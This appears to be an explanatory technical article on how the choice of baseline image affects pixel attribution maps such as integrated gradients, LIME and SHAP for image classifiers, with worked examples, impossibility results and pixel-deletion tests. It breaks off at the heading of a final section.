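# Baseline choice and the reliability of pixel attribution maps for image classifiers

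## What attribution maps are and why a reference image is needed

A pixel attribution map gives each pixel or region of a photograph a score for how much it contributed to a particular output of a neural network. Researchers also call them saliency maps or sensitivity maps, and usually display them as heatmaps. The best-known methods for making these maps date from 2013 to 2017.

Many of these methods compare the photograph with a second picture, the baseline, which stands for "nothing there". Changing the baseline can change the map, even when the photograph and the network stay the same. How much that matters depends on what the map is for. People often use these maps to find out why a classifier got a picture wrong, or whether it relies on the background instead of the object.

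### Scores and gradients

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture as input and computes one number, called a logit, for each class in a fixed list. Experiments very often use the 1,000 classes of the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

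A map of the goldfinch logit can differ from a map of the goldfinch probability. The probability can rise because the goldfinch logit rose or because the other logits fell, so a map of the probability mixes evidence for a goldfinch with evidence against everything else. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

Most of the methods start from the gradient. For one picture and one class, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each colour value of each pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the logit would change if that value increased slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes.

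### The main methods

The simplest map is the **plain gradient**. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient across the colour channels and drew the result as a picture. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight indicates its importance. A deep network is roughly linear close to any given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that linear approximation.

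Plain gradients have two known troubles. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe the maps as noisy, with bright pixels that look randomly chosen to a human eye. Slopes can also go flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit, although without it the output would be 0. ("Without it" here already means "at zero", which is a choice of baseline.)

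**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope for each pixel by the pixel's value. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. But Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background always gets zero attribution, even when the classifier correctly predicts a ball.

**Integrated gradients** (IG) fades from a baseline image, which the user supplies, to the photograph in small steps, usually between 20 and 300. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's total change from baseline to photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method and used a black baseline for images.

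Smilkov and colleagues proposed **SmoothGrad** to reduce noise in attribution maps. It makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. SmoothGrad can also be combined with other gradient methods, including IG.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) distributes the class score backwards from the output to the pixels, layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that for a simple class of networks, one common version of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input.

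**Occlusion** does not use gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped and the top class became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball.

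**LIME** divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) grey out random sets of patches, run the classifier on each altered copy, and fit a simple linear model that predicts the class score from which patches remain. A patch's weight in that model is its attribution score.

**SHAP** uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are pixels or patches, and each one's score is the average change in the classifier's output when it is added to those already present, taken over every order in which they can be added. Exact calculation is infeasible for more than about 20 players, so practical versions approximate the scores.

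**Grad-CAM** (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids that each respond to some pattern in the picture. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. On the networks used in the paper, the result is a map of 14 by 14 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph.

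| Method | What receives a score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixel | None |
| Gradient times input | Pixel | Built in: a picture whose values are all zero |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel | Explicit: the user supplies it |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | None, unless the user multiplies by the input or adds it to IG |
| LRP | Pixel | Built in: usually zero |
| Occlusion | Square patch | Built in: the colour of the square |
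| LIME | Superpixel | Built in: the fill colour, originally grey |
| SHAP | Pixel or patch | Explicit: the user must define "absent", though software has defaults |
| Grad-CAM | Cell of a coarse grid | None in the input picture |

Built-in baselines are easy to overlook, especially zero, because its meaning depends on how the images were preprocessed. Engineers commonly subtract the average training image from every picture before passing it to the network. Simonyan and colleagues did this, so an input of all zeros to their network represents the average training image, which for ImageNet is close to a uniform grey. Without this subtraction, zero usually means black. Someone who runs gradient times input on both kinds of network is therefore using two different baselines, even if the formula and settings are the same.

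Scores can be negative, meaning that a pixel counted against the class. Many published maps show only absolute values, so a bright patch may be evidence for or against the prediction. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest that the sign of a slope depends on context. For example, slopes are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background.

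### What a missing pixel looks like

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. People hold a cause responsible for an outcome by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. But an ordinary image classifier has no way to mark a pixel as absent. Every pixel must have some colour, and the network uses that colour in its computation. The state of a pixel that counts as absent is called missingness, and each baseline is one definition of it.

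A black baseline can hide the black parts of an object, although black seems a natural definition of "no information" because a black picture contains no objects. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, applied IG with a black baseline to a photograph of a killer whale that the network had classified correctly, and the map left out the black parts of the animal. IG multiplies by the difference between each pixel and its baseline value, so black pixels get an attribution of zero. A black pixel in the corner of a dim photograph may well mean "no information", but on the whale it is part of the object, and IG cannot distinguish the two cases.

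A white baseline has the same problem with white objects, and any other single-colour baseline has it with objects of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which a model predicts a patient's risk from measurements that include blood sugar. A blood sugar reading of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of all zeros it would get an attribution score of zero.

This behaviour follows from the baseline's purpose, which is to mark what should get no credit. A method that credited absent features would be worse. The problem is that the colour used to represent absence is also a colour that real objects can have.

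The baseline can also be random noise, a blurred copy of the photograph, or other photographs from the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues accepted that noise signals absence as well as black does. They noted that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, but that is an argument about appearance. They also said that the baseline should have a class score near zero and carry no signal of its own. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because a tiny, carefully designed alteration can give a photograph of a microscope an elephant score of zero while the microscope remains plainly visible.

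### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network computes, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects to be important. Good classifiers often use the object being classified, so the two properties often coincide and are easy to confuse.

Sturmfels and colleagues use handwritten digits to show that the map that looks best may not show what the network relies on. In their altered dataset, the brightness of the top left corner encodes the correct label, and a network trained on it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They compared a map from an edge detector with some blurring, which ignores the network, with one from a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines drawn from the training images. The edge detector traced the digit clearly, so anyone choosing by eye would have picked its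 map. The integrated gradients variant marked the corner, and removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily.

Researchers routinely judged attribution maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues judged them partly by visual coherence, or whether the highlights fall on the object rather than the background, and say they had no ground truth to use instead. If a classifier does use the background, a map that highlights only the object looks better by this criterion but is wrong. A milder version of the problem affects tests that measure how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients (IG) also highlighted the leaf, which may have contributed to the prediction.

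### Wrong predictions and wrong cues

Ribeiro and colleagues show an image that a network misclassified, giving its highest probability, 0.32, to "electric guitar" and only 0.24 to the correct class, "acoustic guitar". Their map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have, and they concluded that the error was reasonable.

A map of a misclassified image can explain either the predicted class or the true one. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that users often want to know why the classifier favored one class over another, and that most maps do not address this. For example, a fretboard is some reason to say "guitar" but does not obviously favor "electric" over "acoustic". The choice of class is separate from the choice of baseline, and the map depends on both.

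A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label names. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) gives the example of a highway behind a car. Nothing in ordinary training stops a network from using the highway. Its accuracy can stay high on test photographs from the same source, because those cars are on highways too, but it fails when the surroundings change.

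Designers of attribution methods have had these uses in mind from early on. Zeiler and Fergus introduced their grey square to test whether a network was locating the object or just using its surroundings. Selvaraju and colleagues list understanding failures and finding bias in datasets among the benefits of Grad-CAM.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. It misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf, and the LIME map for that photograph highlighted the snow. The map therefore both explained an error and exposed a spurious feature. But LIME measured the effect of turning the snow grey. If the fill colour had been white, the "absent" patches would still have been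 light areas at the bottom, and the map for the same classifier would quite possibly have highlighted little of the snow.

Nobody has a true map to check the others against. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors in the map from errors in the network or problems with the altered test images, so they turned to mathematics. Other researchers have continued to test maps empirically. Some remove or restore pixels in order of their scores (the deletion and insertion tests), which can produce out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those in the training data. Some compare baselines, or plant a cue in the training data so that they know the right answer. Others study classifiers trained on ordinary data, including one that relied on a watermark in photographs of horses, or show the maps to people and record what they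 conclude.

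## How the baseline enters the mathematics

Sundararajan and colleagues chose properties, or axioms, that they thought any attribution method should have, and then built integrated gradients (IG) to have them. IG has these properties whatever the baseline. Its formula specifies how to divide the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score among the pixels, but the user sets that difference by choosing the baseline.

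### From slopes to integrated gradients

F is the function that turns an input into a class score, x is the photograph, and x′ is the baseline. The subscript i marks one colour value, so xᵢ is that value in the photograph and x′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the baseline. In the examples below, a pixel value of 0 is black and 1 is white.

Plain gradients break the sensitivity axiom. If the photograph and the baseline differ in a single value and their scores differ too, that value must get some credit, because nothing else could have changed the score. Plain gradients give it none where the saturating function from the previous section levels off after climbing from 0 to 1.

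The gradient fails here because it measures the slope only at the end of the climb. IG measures it all the way up. It moves from the baseline to the photograph in a straight line, through the blended images x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the image is the baseline, at α = 0.5 it is an even blend, and at α = 1 it is the photograph. During a small step dα, value i changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, and this moves the score by the slope times the change. Adding up these contributions over the whole line gives the formula:

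IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the line. For the saturating function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half. The average slope of 0.5 times the input change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the function's full rise.

Completeness follows from the same bookkeeping. In each small step, the score changes by the sum of all the pixels' contributions to that step. Adding these sums over every step gives the total change in score, F(x) − F(x′). Adding the same numbers pixel by pixel gives the attributions. The two totals must agree:

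IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Sensitivity then follows. If only one input value differs from the baseline, every other attribution is zero, so that input receives the whole difference in score.

IG also gives zero to any input value that does not affect F, since the slope of F with respect to that value is zero everywhere. It preserves weighted sums, so the map for an average of two networks is the average of their maps. The remaining axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently their layers are arranged. IG meets this requirement because it uses only the slopes of F. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) fails it because it uses ratios of finite differences instead of slopes, and the chain rule, which allows slopes to be combined across layers, does not hold for such ratios.

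Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of tiny networks to prove the point. Both use the ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

- ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The two networks produce the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients (IG) attributes 1.5 to the first feature and −0.5 to the second in both networks, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives different attributions for the two networks.

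### Computing the sum, and checking it

Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With too few points the result is wrong, and checking completeness can reveal the error. For the earlier saturating function, 5 evenly spaced points at inputs of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 have slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an attribution of 0.8 instead of 1. With 51 points, the attribution is 0.98.

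Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in scores, and adding steps if the two disagree. They found that the usual 20 to 300 steps brought the sum within 5 per cent of the difference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 steps. This is a good check on the arithmetic, but it covers only the total, so errors on different pixels can cancel. A map made with a badly chosen baseline also passes as easily as any other.

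Saturation also occurs along the line from the baseline to the image. For real classifiers, the score tends to rise early and then level off, so most of the line runs through the flat part. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) compares separate maps for the rising and flat parts, computed on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. The two maps differed a lot. The map from the flat part was visibly noisier, and the full IG map resembled it more than the other. Completeness allows this because the contributions of all pixels on the flat part must sum to nearly zero, but individual pixels can still collect large positive or negative amounts.

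### Is integrated gradients the only choice?

Curved routes from baseline to photograph also satisfy completeness, since the total depends only on the two endpoints, but they divide it differently among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable pixels alike, and that methods based on routes, whether straight or curved, are the only ones that satisfy their other axioms.

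Both claims needed correction. The claim about the other axioms relied on a result from economics about sharing the cost of a joint project, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that neither condition holds for neural networks, and gives a counterexample. Sundararajan and colleagues had proved the claim about the straight line directly, but other researchers found counterexamples to it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves corrected versions with extra axioms. One applies to methods that are complete and linear, ignore unused inputs, and never give negative credit when the score can only rise on the way from the baseline. Any such method must be an average over routes on which no pixel ever reverses direction.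 The proof first covers smooth functions, then extends to many ordinary networks.

Averages over routes include the Shapley value, so even this leaves a choice. Consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). IG gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over both orders, and gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also note that IG is undefined for the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), because the function has no gradient at any point on the straight line.

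None of the corrected theorems picks a baseline either. Each takes it as given.

### Two small examples

In a simple example, a classifier gives an image of three pixels, a, b and c, the score f = 2a + b − c. The image (0, 1, 0.5), in which a is black, b is white and c is mid-grey, scores 0.5. The slopes are 2, 1 and −1 everywhere, so IG multiplies each slope by that pixel's value minus its baseline value.

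| Baseline | a | b | c | Sum | Score of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| White | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Mid-grey | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

Every row satisfies completeness, because its attributions sum to 0.5 minus the baseline's score. But a reader who saw only the first row would conclude that pixel a is irrelevant and b matters most, while the second row alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. Pixel c counts against the class in one row and for it in the next. Each row is correct for its own baseline. The dark pixel a lowers the class score by 2 points compared with a white picture, but does not change it compared with a black one.

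This classifier has no saturation, interactions or noise, and its behaviour is completely known. The disagreement comes entirely from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

When pixels interact in a classifier, the baseline also affects the attributions through the slopes. For example, the score f = ab is high only if both pixels, a and b, are bright. A photograph with pixel values (1, 1) has a score of 1. The slope for each pixel is the current value of the other.

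With a baseline of (0, 0), both pixels brighten together from 0 to 1. Each has an average slope of 0.5 and a change of 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5. With a baseline of (0, 0.5), pixel b rises from 0.5 to 1 and averages 0.75, so pixel a gets 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. Pixel a still averages 0.5, but b changes by only 0.5, so b gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Changing the baseline for b raised the attribution for a by half, even though the value of a did not change in either the photograph or the baseline. In a real network, where a great many pixels interact, the baseline colour in one corner of an image can in principle affect the scores in another.

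*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) helps explain where the extra credit comes from. IG gives each input the effects it has by itself, measured from the baseline, plus a share of the effects it has jointly with others. With a baseline of (0, 0), brightening either pixel alone has no effect, so the full point is a joint effect and the pixels split it equally. With a baseline of (0, 0.5), b starts at half brightness, so brightening a alone adds 0.5 to a's credit. The other 0.5 is a joint effect, and each pixel gets half of it. Sarpong and Commey use the same function with a baseline of (1, 0), where a is already at its final value and b gets the full point.

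All three of these baselines have a score of exactly zero, so the advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero score gives no reason to prefer one over the others, although it would at least have supported choosing black in the linear example.

In the product example, turning either pixel black lowers the score from 1 to 0. These two drops add up to 2, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1. An attribution of 0.5 therefore cannot mean that the score would fall by 0.5 if that pixel were turned black.

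### The blind spot for the baseline colour

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) also hid the black parts of the killer whale in the previous section, and no property of the network can change this. In the linear example, pixel a has the largest weight of the three but still receives zero attribution with a black baseline.

The sensitivity axiom does not prevent pixels that match the baseline from getting zero credit, because it only concerns values that differ from the baseline. Pixels close to the baseline are also affected. With a black baseline, a very dark pixel can get some credit, but its average slope must be large to make up for the small change in its value.

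The effect also applies to each colour channel separately. A pure red pixel has a red value of 1 and green and blue values of 0. With a black baseline, only the red value can receive attribution, even if the network relies mainly on the lack of green.

Changing to a more elaborate baseline often moves the blind spot instead of removing it. A blurred copy of the photograph is nearly identical to the original wherever the surface is smooth, so IG then favours edges and fine texture over plain areas. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a maximum distance baseline, which gives every pixel the value furthest from its own, so no pixel has a change of zero. But this turns a dark object on a light background into a light object on a dark background. The outline remains, so this baseline can hardly represent the absence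 of the object.

### Reversing the colour code

Zero means black only by convention. Suppose an engineer stores every picture as a negative, with 0 for white and 1 for black, and adjusts the network's first layer so that every picture keeps its old score. If the engineer leaves the baseline at zero, the attribution map changes to the one that a white baseline would have given before.

The proof takes two lines. Let v be the old value of a pixel and u = 1 − v the new one.

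- The change from the baseline used to be v − 1 for a white baseline. It is now u − 0 = 1 − v, the same number with the opposite sign.
- The slope with respect to u is the slope with respect to v with the opposite sign, because raising u lowers v.

The two minus signs cancel, so the attribution is the same. In the linear example, the recoded classifier is 2 − 2u₁ − u₂ + u₃ and the recoded photograph is (1, 0, 0.5). With a baseline of zero, the attributions are −2, 0 and 0.5, the same values as in the "White" row of the table.

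The general principle is affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, illustrate it with temperature, arguing that attributions should not depend on whether a model takes its input in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This holds only if the baseline is converted along with the input. A baseline of 0 °C has to become 32 °F, because leaving it at 0 would make the reference much colder. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) gives a short proof for the cost-sharing rule on which IG rests, using the same cancellation as above, but only for positive scale factors. The version in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* allows any nonzero factor, so it also covers a reversal, where the factor is −1.

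### Shifting the inputs

A well-known criticism of attribution maps depends on this point. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add a fixed amount m to every input and cancel its effect in the network's first layer. A neuron in that layer computes w·x + b, where w is its weights and b is a constant called the bias. If the input becomes x + m, the neuron's result changes by w·m. Subtracting w·m from the bias restores the old result, so everything after that is identical in the two networks, including the slopes.

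*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* compares attribution maps from two networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. One network, with three layers of 1,024 neurons, took pixel values from 0 to 1. An equivalent network took the same images with values from −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3 per cent of the test digits correctly. Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input, LRP and IG with a baseline of zero gave different ones. SmoothGrad gave matching maps only when the method it averaged did.

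Kindermans and colleagues concluded that these methods violate input invariance, their requirement that a change with no effect on the prediction should have no effect on the map. Implementation invariance does not apply here, because the twins take different numbers as input and are therefore different functions.

But in the second coding, black is −1 and zero is white, so a baseline of zero is a different picture. The same thing happens in the linear example. Shifting its photograph by −1 gives (−1, 0, −0.5), and gradient times input then yields −2, 0 and 0.5, which are the values in the "White" row. The two maps matched when Kindermans and colleagues set the IG baseline to the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both codings.

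They then found shifts for which this remedy also fails. When they added a checkerboard to every digit and cancelled it in the bias, the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps even with a uniformly dark baseline. They also designed shifts to produce a map of their choice. For gradient times input on one chosen digit, the shift m = s/g − x, where g is the gradient and s the desired map, makes the result equal s. When s was a hand-drawn cat and the shift was limited to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, the maps for a digit showed a cat.

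Affine scale invariance suggests that the baseline should shift with the inputs. If a checkerboard is added to every input, the checkerboard represents black in the new coding, and a uniformly dark picture no longer does. With x′ + m as the baseline, the difference between input and baseline is (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, as before. The gradients are also the same, so the IG map is unchanged for the checkerboard, the cat or any other fixed shift.

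This reply seems right, and it answers the charge that IG is inconsistent. But it does not help someone who receives a network and its preprocessed data without knowing how either was altered, because they cannot tell from the values which input means "nothing there". Kindermans and colleagues remark that anyone would notice a cat, but that the same tampering in a model of sound or language might go unnoticed. They propose normalising the data to undo such shifts, but warn that no single normalisation will handle every possible transformation.

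### Averaging over many baselines

If no single reference is right, one can use many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which is the average of the IG maps for baselines drawn from a distribution D:

EGᵢ = average over x′ from D and α from 0 to 1 of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

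D is usually the training data. Computing a full IG map for every training image would take too long, so the method repeatedly draws one image and a random point on the line between that image and the input, and takes the gradient there. It then averages the results.

Completeness still holds, but the attributions now add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the baselines. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the method to bank forecasts, notes that the method reduces to IG if D contains a single baseline, and that with a wider D it explains the gap to an average reference instead of the gap to a particular one.

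Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients outperformed IG on 17 of 18 measures in a benchmark using synthetic, correlated data. The margins were mostly small (3.73 against 3.67 on one measure, where plain gradients scored 0.10), and the data were not images. However, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that, with the same number of samples, expected gradients converges more slowly than IG because it has to average over baselines as well as along each line.

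For a linear classifier, averaging attributions over several baselines only moves the blind spot to the average colour, although averaging is often presented as a cure. In the example with f = 2a + b − c, if black and white are equally likely baselines, the average of their rows is (−1, 0.5, 0), the same as the mid-grey row. Pixel c gets −0.5 against black and +0.5 against white, and the two cancel. In general, a pixel's averaged attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average baseline, so a pixel that matches the average baseline gets zero.

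When pixels interact, averaging attributions over several baselines is no longer equivalent to using the average baseline. For f = ab at (1, 1), averaging over black and white gives each pixel 0.25, while a mid-grey baseline gives each 0.375. So in a real network an average-coloured pixel can get credit, but the blind spot is probably weakened rather than eliminated.

Expected gradients also has a family resemblance to SmoothGrad. Let the baselines be copies of the photograph with random noise ε added, so x′ = x + ε. Then xᵢ − x′ᵢ = −εᵢ, and the point on the line is x + (1 − α)ε. (The derivation in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* drops the minus sign.) Both methods now average gradients at noisy versions of the photograph, with two differences:

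- Expected gradients multiplies each gradient by the noise, −εᵢ, while the variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input uses the whole noisy pixel, xᵢ + εᵢ.
- Expected gradients samples points all along the line from the noisy copy to the photograph, while SmoothGrad always uses the noisy copy.

SmoothGrad times input and expected gradients have similar formulas but can give different maps. For the linear classifier with unclipped noise, SmoothGrad times input averages out to (0, 1, −0.5), which is the map for a black baseline. Expected gradients averages out to zero for every pixel because the baselines are centred on the photograph, so their average difference from it is zero.

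*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that noise of this kind makes maps smooth because it varies each pixel independently. In a natural photograph, a pixel closely resembles its neighbours, so a network can use one and neglect the rest. Independent noise destroys this resemblance and spreads the attribution across neighbouring pixels. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that part of the smoothness comes from the noise and not from how the network processes real photographs.

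Using a distribution of baselines still requires choosing which distribution, and researchers keep proposing alternatives. According to *FRInGe* (2026), recent ones include sets of baselines picked to imitate the combinations used in Shapley values and, in particle physics, averages over background events. *FRInGe* itself defines the reference by the classifier's output instead of its input, treating "no information" as the state in which the predicted probabilities are as evenly spread as possible. The user then doesn't have to pick a colour, but the definition of absence depends on the classifier under study.

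### The impossibility theorems

People usually want to know what a classifier would do if something in a photograph were different, rather than how the photograph differs from a black rectangle. For example, they may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that maps from IG, SHAP and every other complete and linear method are not generally guaranteed to answer such questions.

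The theorem concerns a test in which a user looks at the attribution of one feature, such as a pixel, and decides between two accounts of how the score responds when that feature varies within a small window around its current value. For example, the user might have to decide whether the score stays the same or rises. The theorem requires two conditions.

- **The baseline reaches outside the window.** A black baseline does, for any pixel that is not already close to black. So does the training set, if at least one image has a value outside the window.
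- **The model could be flexible.** The class of possible models must include those that follow either account inside the window and consist of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than before. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution must equal the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

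Under these conditions, no rule that uses attributions to decide whether a pixel matters can beat a coin toss in the worst case. Any such rule's lowest true positive rate among models where the pixel matters is at most its highest false positive rate among models where the pixel does not matter.

The proof builds models that behave differently near the photograph and have the same attribution. Let the score depend on a single pixel with a brightness of 0.5, let the window run from 0.4 to 0.6, and let the baseline be black. Completeness leaves only one possible attribution, the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. Now compare three models, each with a score of 0.5 at both of those points:

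- One falls gently from 0.5 to 0.4 before the window, then rises steadily through it.
- One is flat everywhere.
- One climbs gently from 0.5 to 0.6 before the window, then falls steadily through it.

The pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero in all three models, although brightening it raises the score in one, lowers it in another and has no effect in the flat one. Changing the curve outside the window can produce any other attribution. If the flat model's score were −0.5 at black, rose to 0.5 before the window and stayed there inside it, the pixel would get an attribution of 1, even though changing it within the window would not affect the score. A classifier may therefore respond to a pixel with zero attribution, and brightening a pixel with positive attribution may not raise the score.

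The baseline can make a complete method unreliable about how the classifier behaves near the photograph. The method must account for the whole change in output between the photograph and a distant baseline, and changes far from the photograph can outweigh those close to it. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, describes the nearby behavior correctly if the neighborhood is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even in a neighborhood that small.

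The researchers also looked at averages, because a worst case that never occurs can be misleading. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a random coefficient a, they showed that under certain baselines the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the true slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets, and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets but were also close to guessing on images.

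The image result calls for some caution because Bilodeau and colleagues treated single pixels as features, sampling ten for each test. People read heatmaps by region, and one pixel rarely makes much difference to a photograph. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, but it concerns what a map guarantees without further knowledge of the model. It does not show that maps of actual classifiers are usually wrong. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once, but IG has those properties. The theorem is about how little a user can infer from them.

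*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The cause is the correlation, not the baseline. When two features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels do, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders.

Bilodeau and colleagues' solution is to state the question precisely and test it directly on the model. To learn whether the score reacts to a pixel, a user changes the pixel at random within the window, runs the model each time, and checks whether the score moves. This test never produces a false positive, and its chance of missing a real effect shrinks with every run. The guarantee requires a limit on how steeply the score can change. If the score can change by at most 1 when a pixel goes from black to white, their formula implies that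 five runs give a 92 per cent chance of catching an effect of 0.01 within a window of 0.05. If the score can change ten times as steeply, a 90 per cent chance takes 57 runs.

A watermark of ten pixels that change together in any combination requires roughly 20,000 runs under the gentler limit, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A whole background has tens of thousands of pixels, so nobody can try every combination. In practice, one has to pick a few large changes, such as painting the background grey, and the result then depends on the colour chosen.

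## Testing maps by removing pixels

If a map marks the pixels that matter to a classifier, removing those pixels should make the class score fall quickly. Researchers use two common tests based on this idea, deletion and insertion, to rank attribution methods without knowing the true map. But the tests must replace each removed pixel with something, so they need a baseline of their own.

### Deletion, insertion and DiffID

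Deletion starts from the photograph and replaces its pixels with a baseline, beginning with those that have the highest attribution. After each step, the tester runs the classifier again and records the class score. The result is the area under the curve of these scores, which is roughly the average score over all the steps. A low area is good because it means the score fell early. Insertion starts from an all-baseline image and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order, so a high area is good. DiffID is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

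Suppose a map ranks four patches of a photograph, and the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 for the full photograph and 0.1 for the baseline image.

| Patches changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

DiffID is 0.66 − 0.40 = 0.26. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most important pixels produces the same image as deleting all the others. A map with the reverse ranking would therefore swap the two averages and have a DiffID of −0.26.

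The tests use only the order of the attributions, so a map that gives the top patch 90 per cent of the total attribution gets the same result as one that gives it 30 per cent, as long as both rank the patches alike. Some researchers track the class probability as the score, while *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) uses the logit.

These tests are still standard. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses all three scores to compare its new version of IG with older ones, on three datasets and three networks.

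### Each baseline favours its own maps

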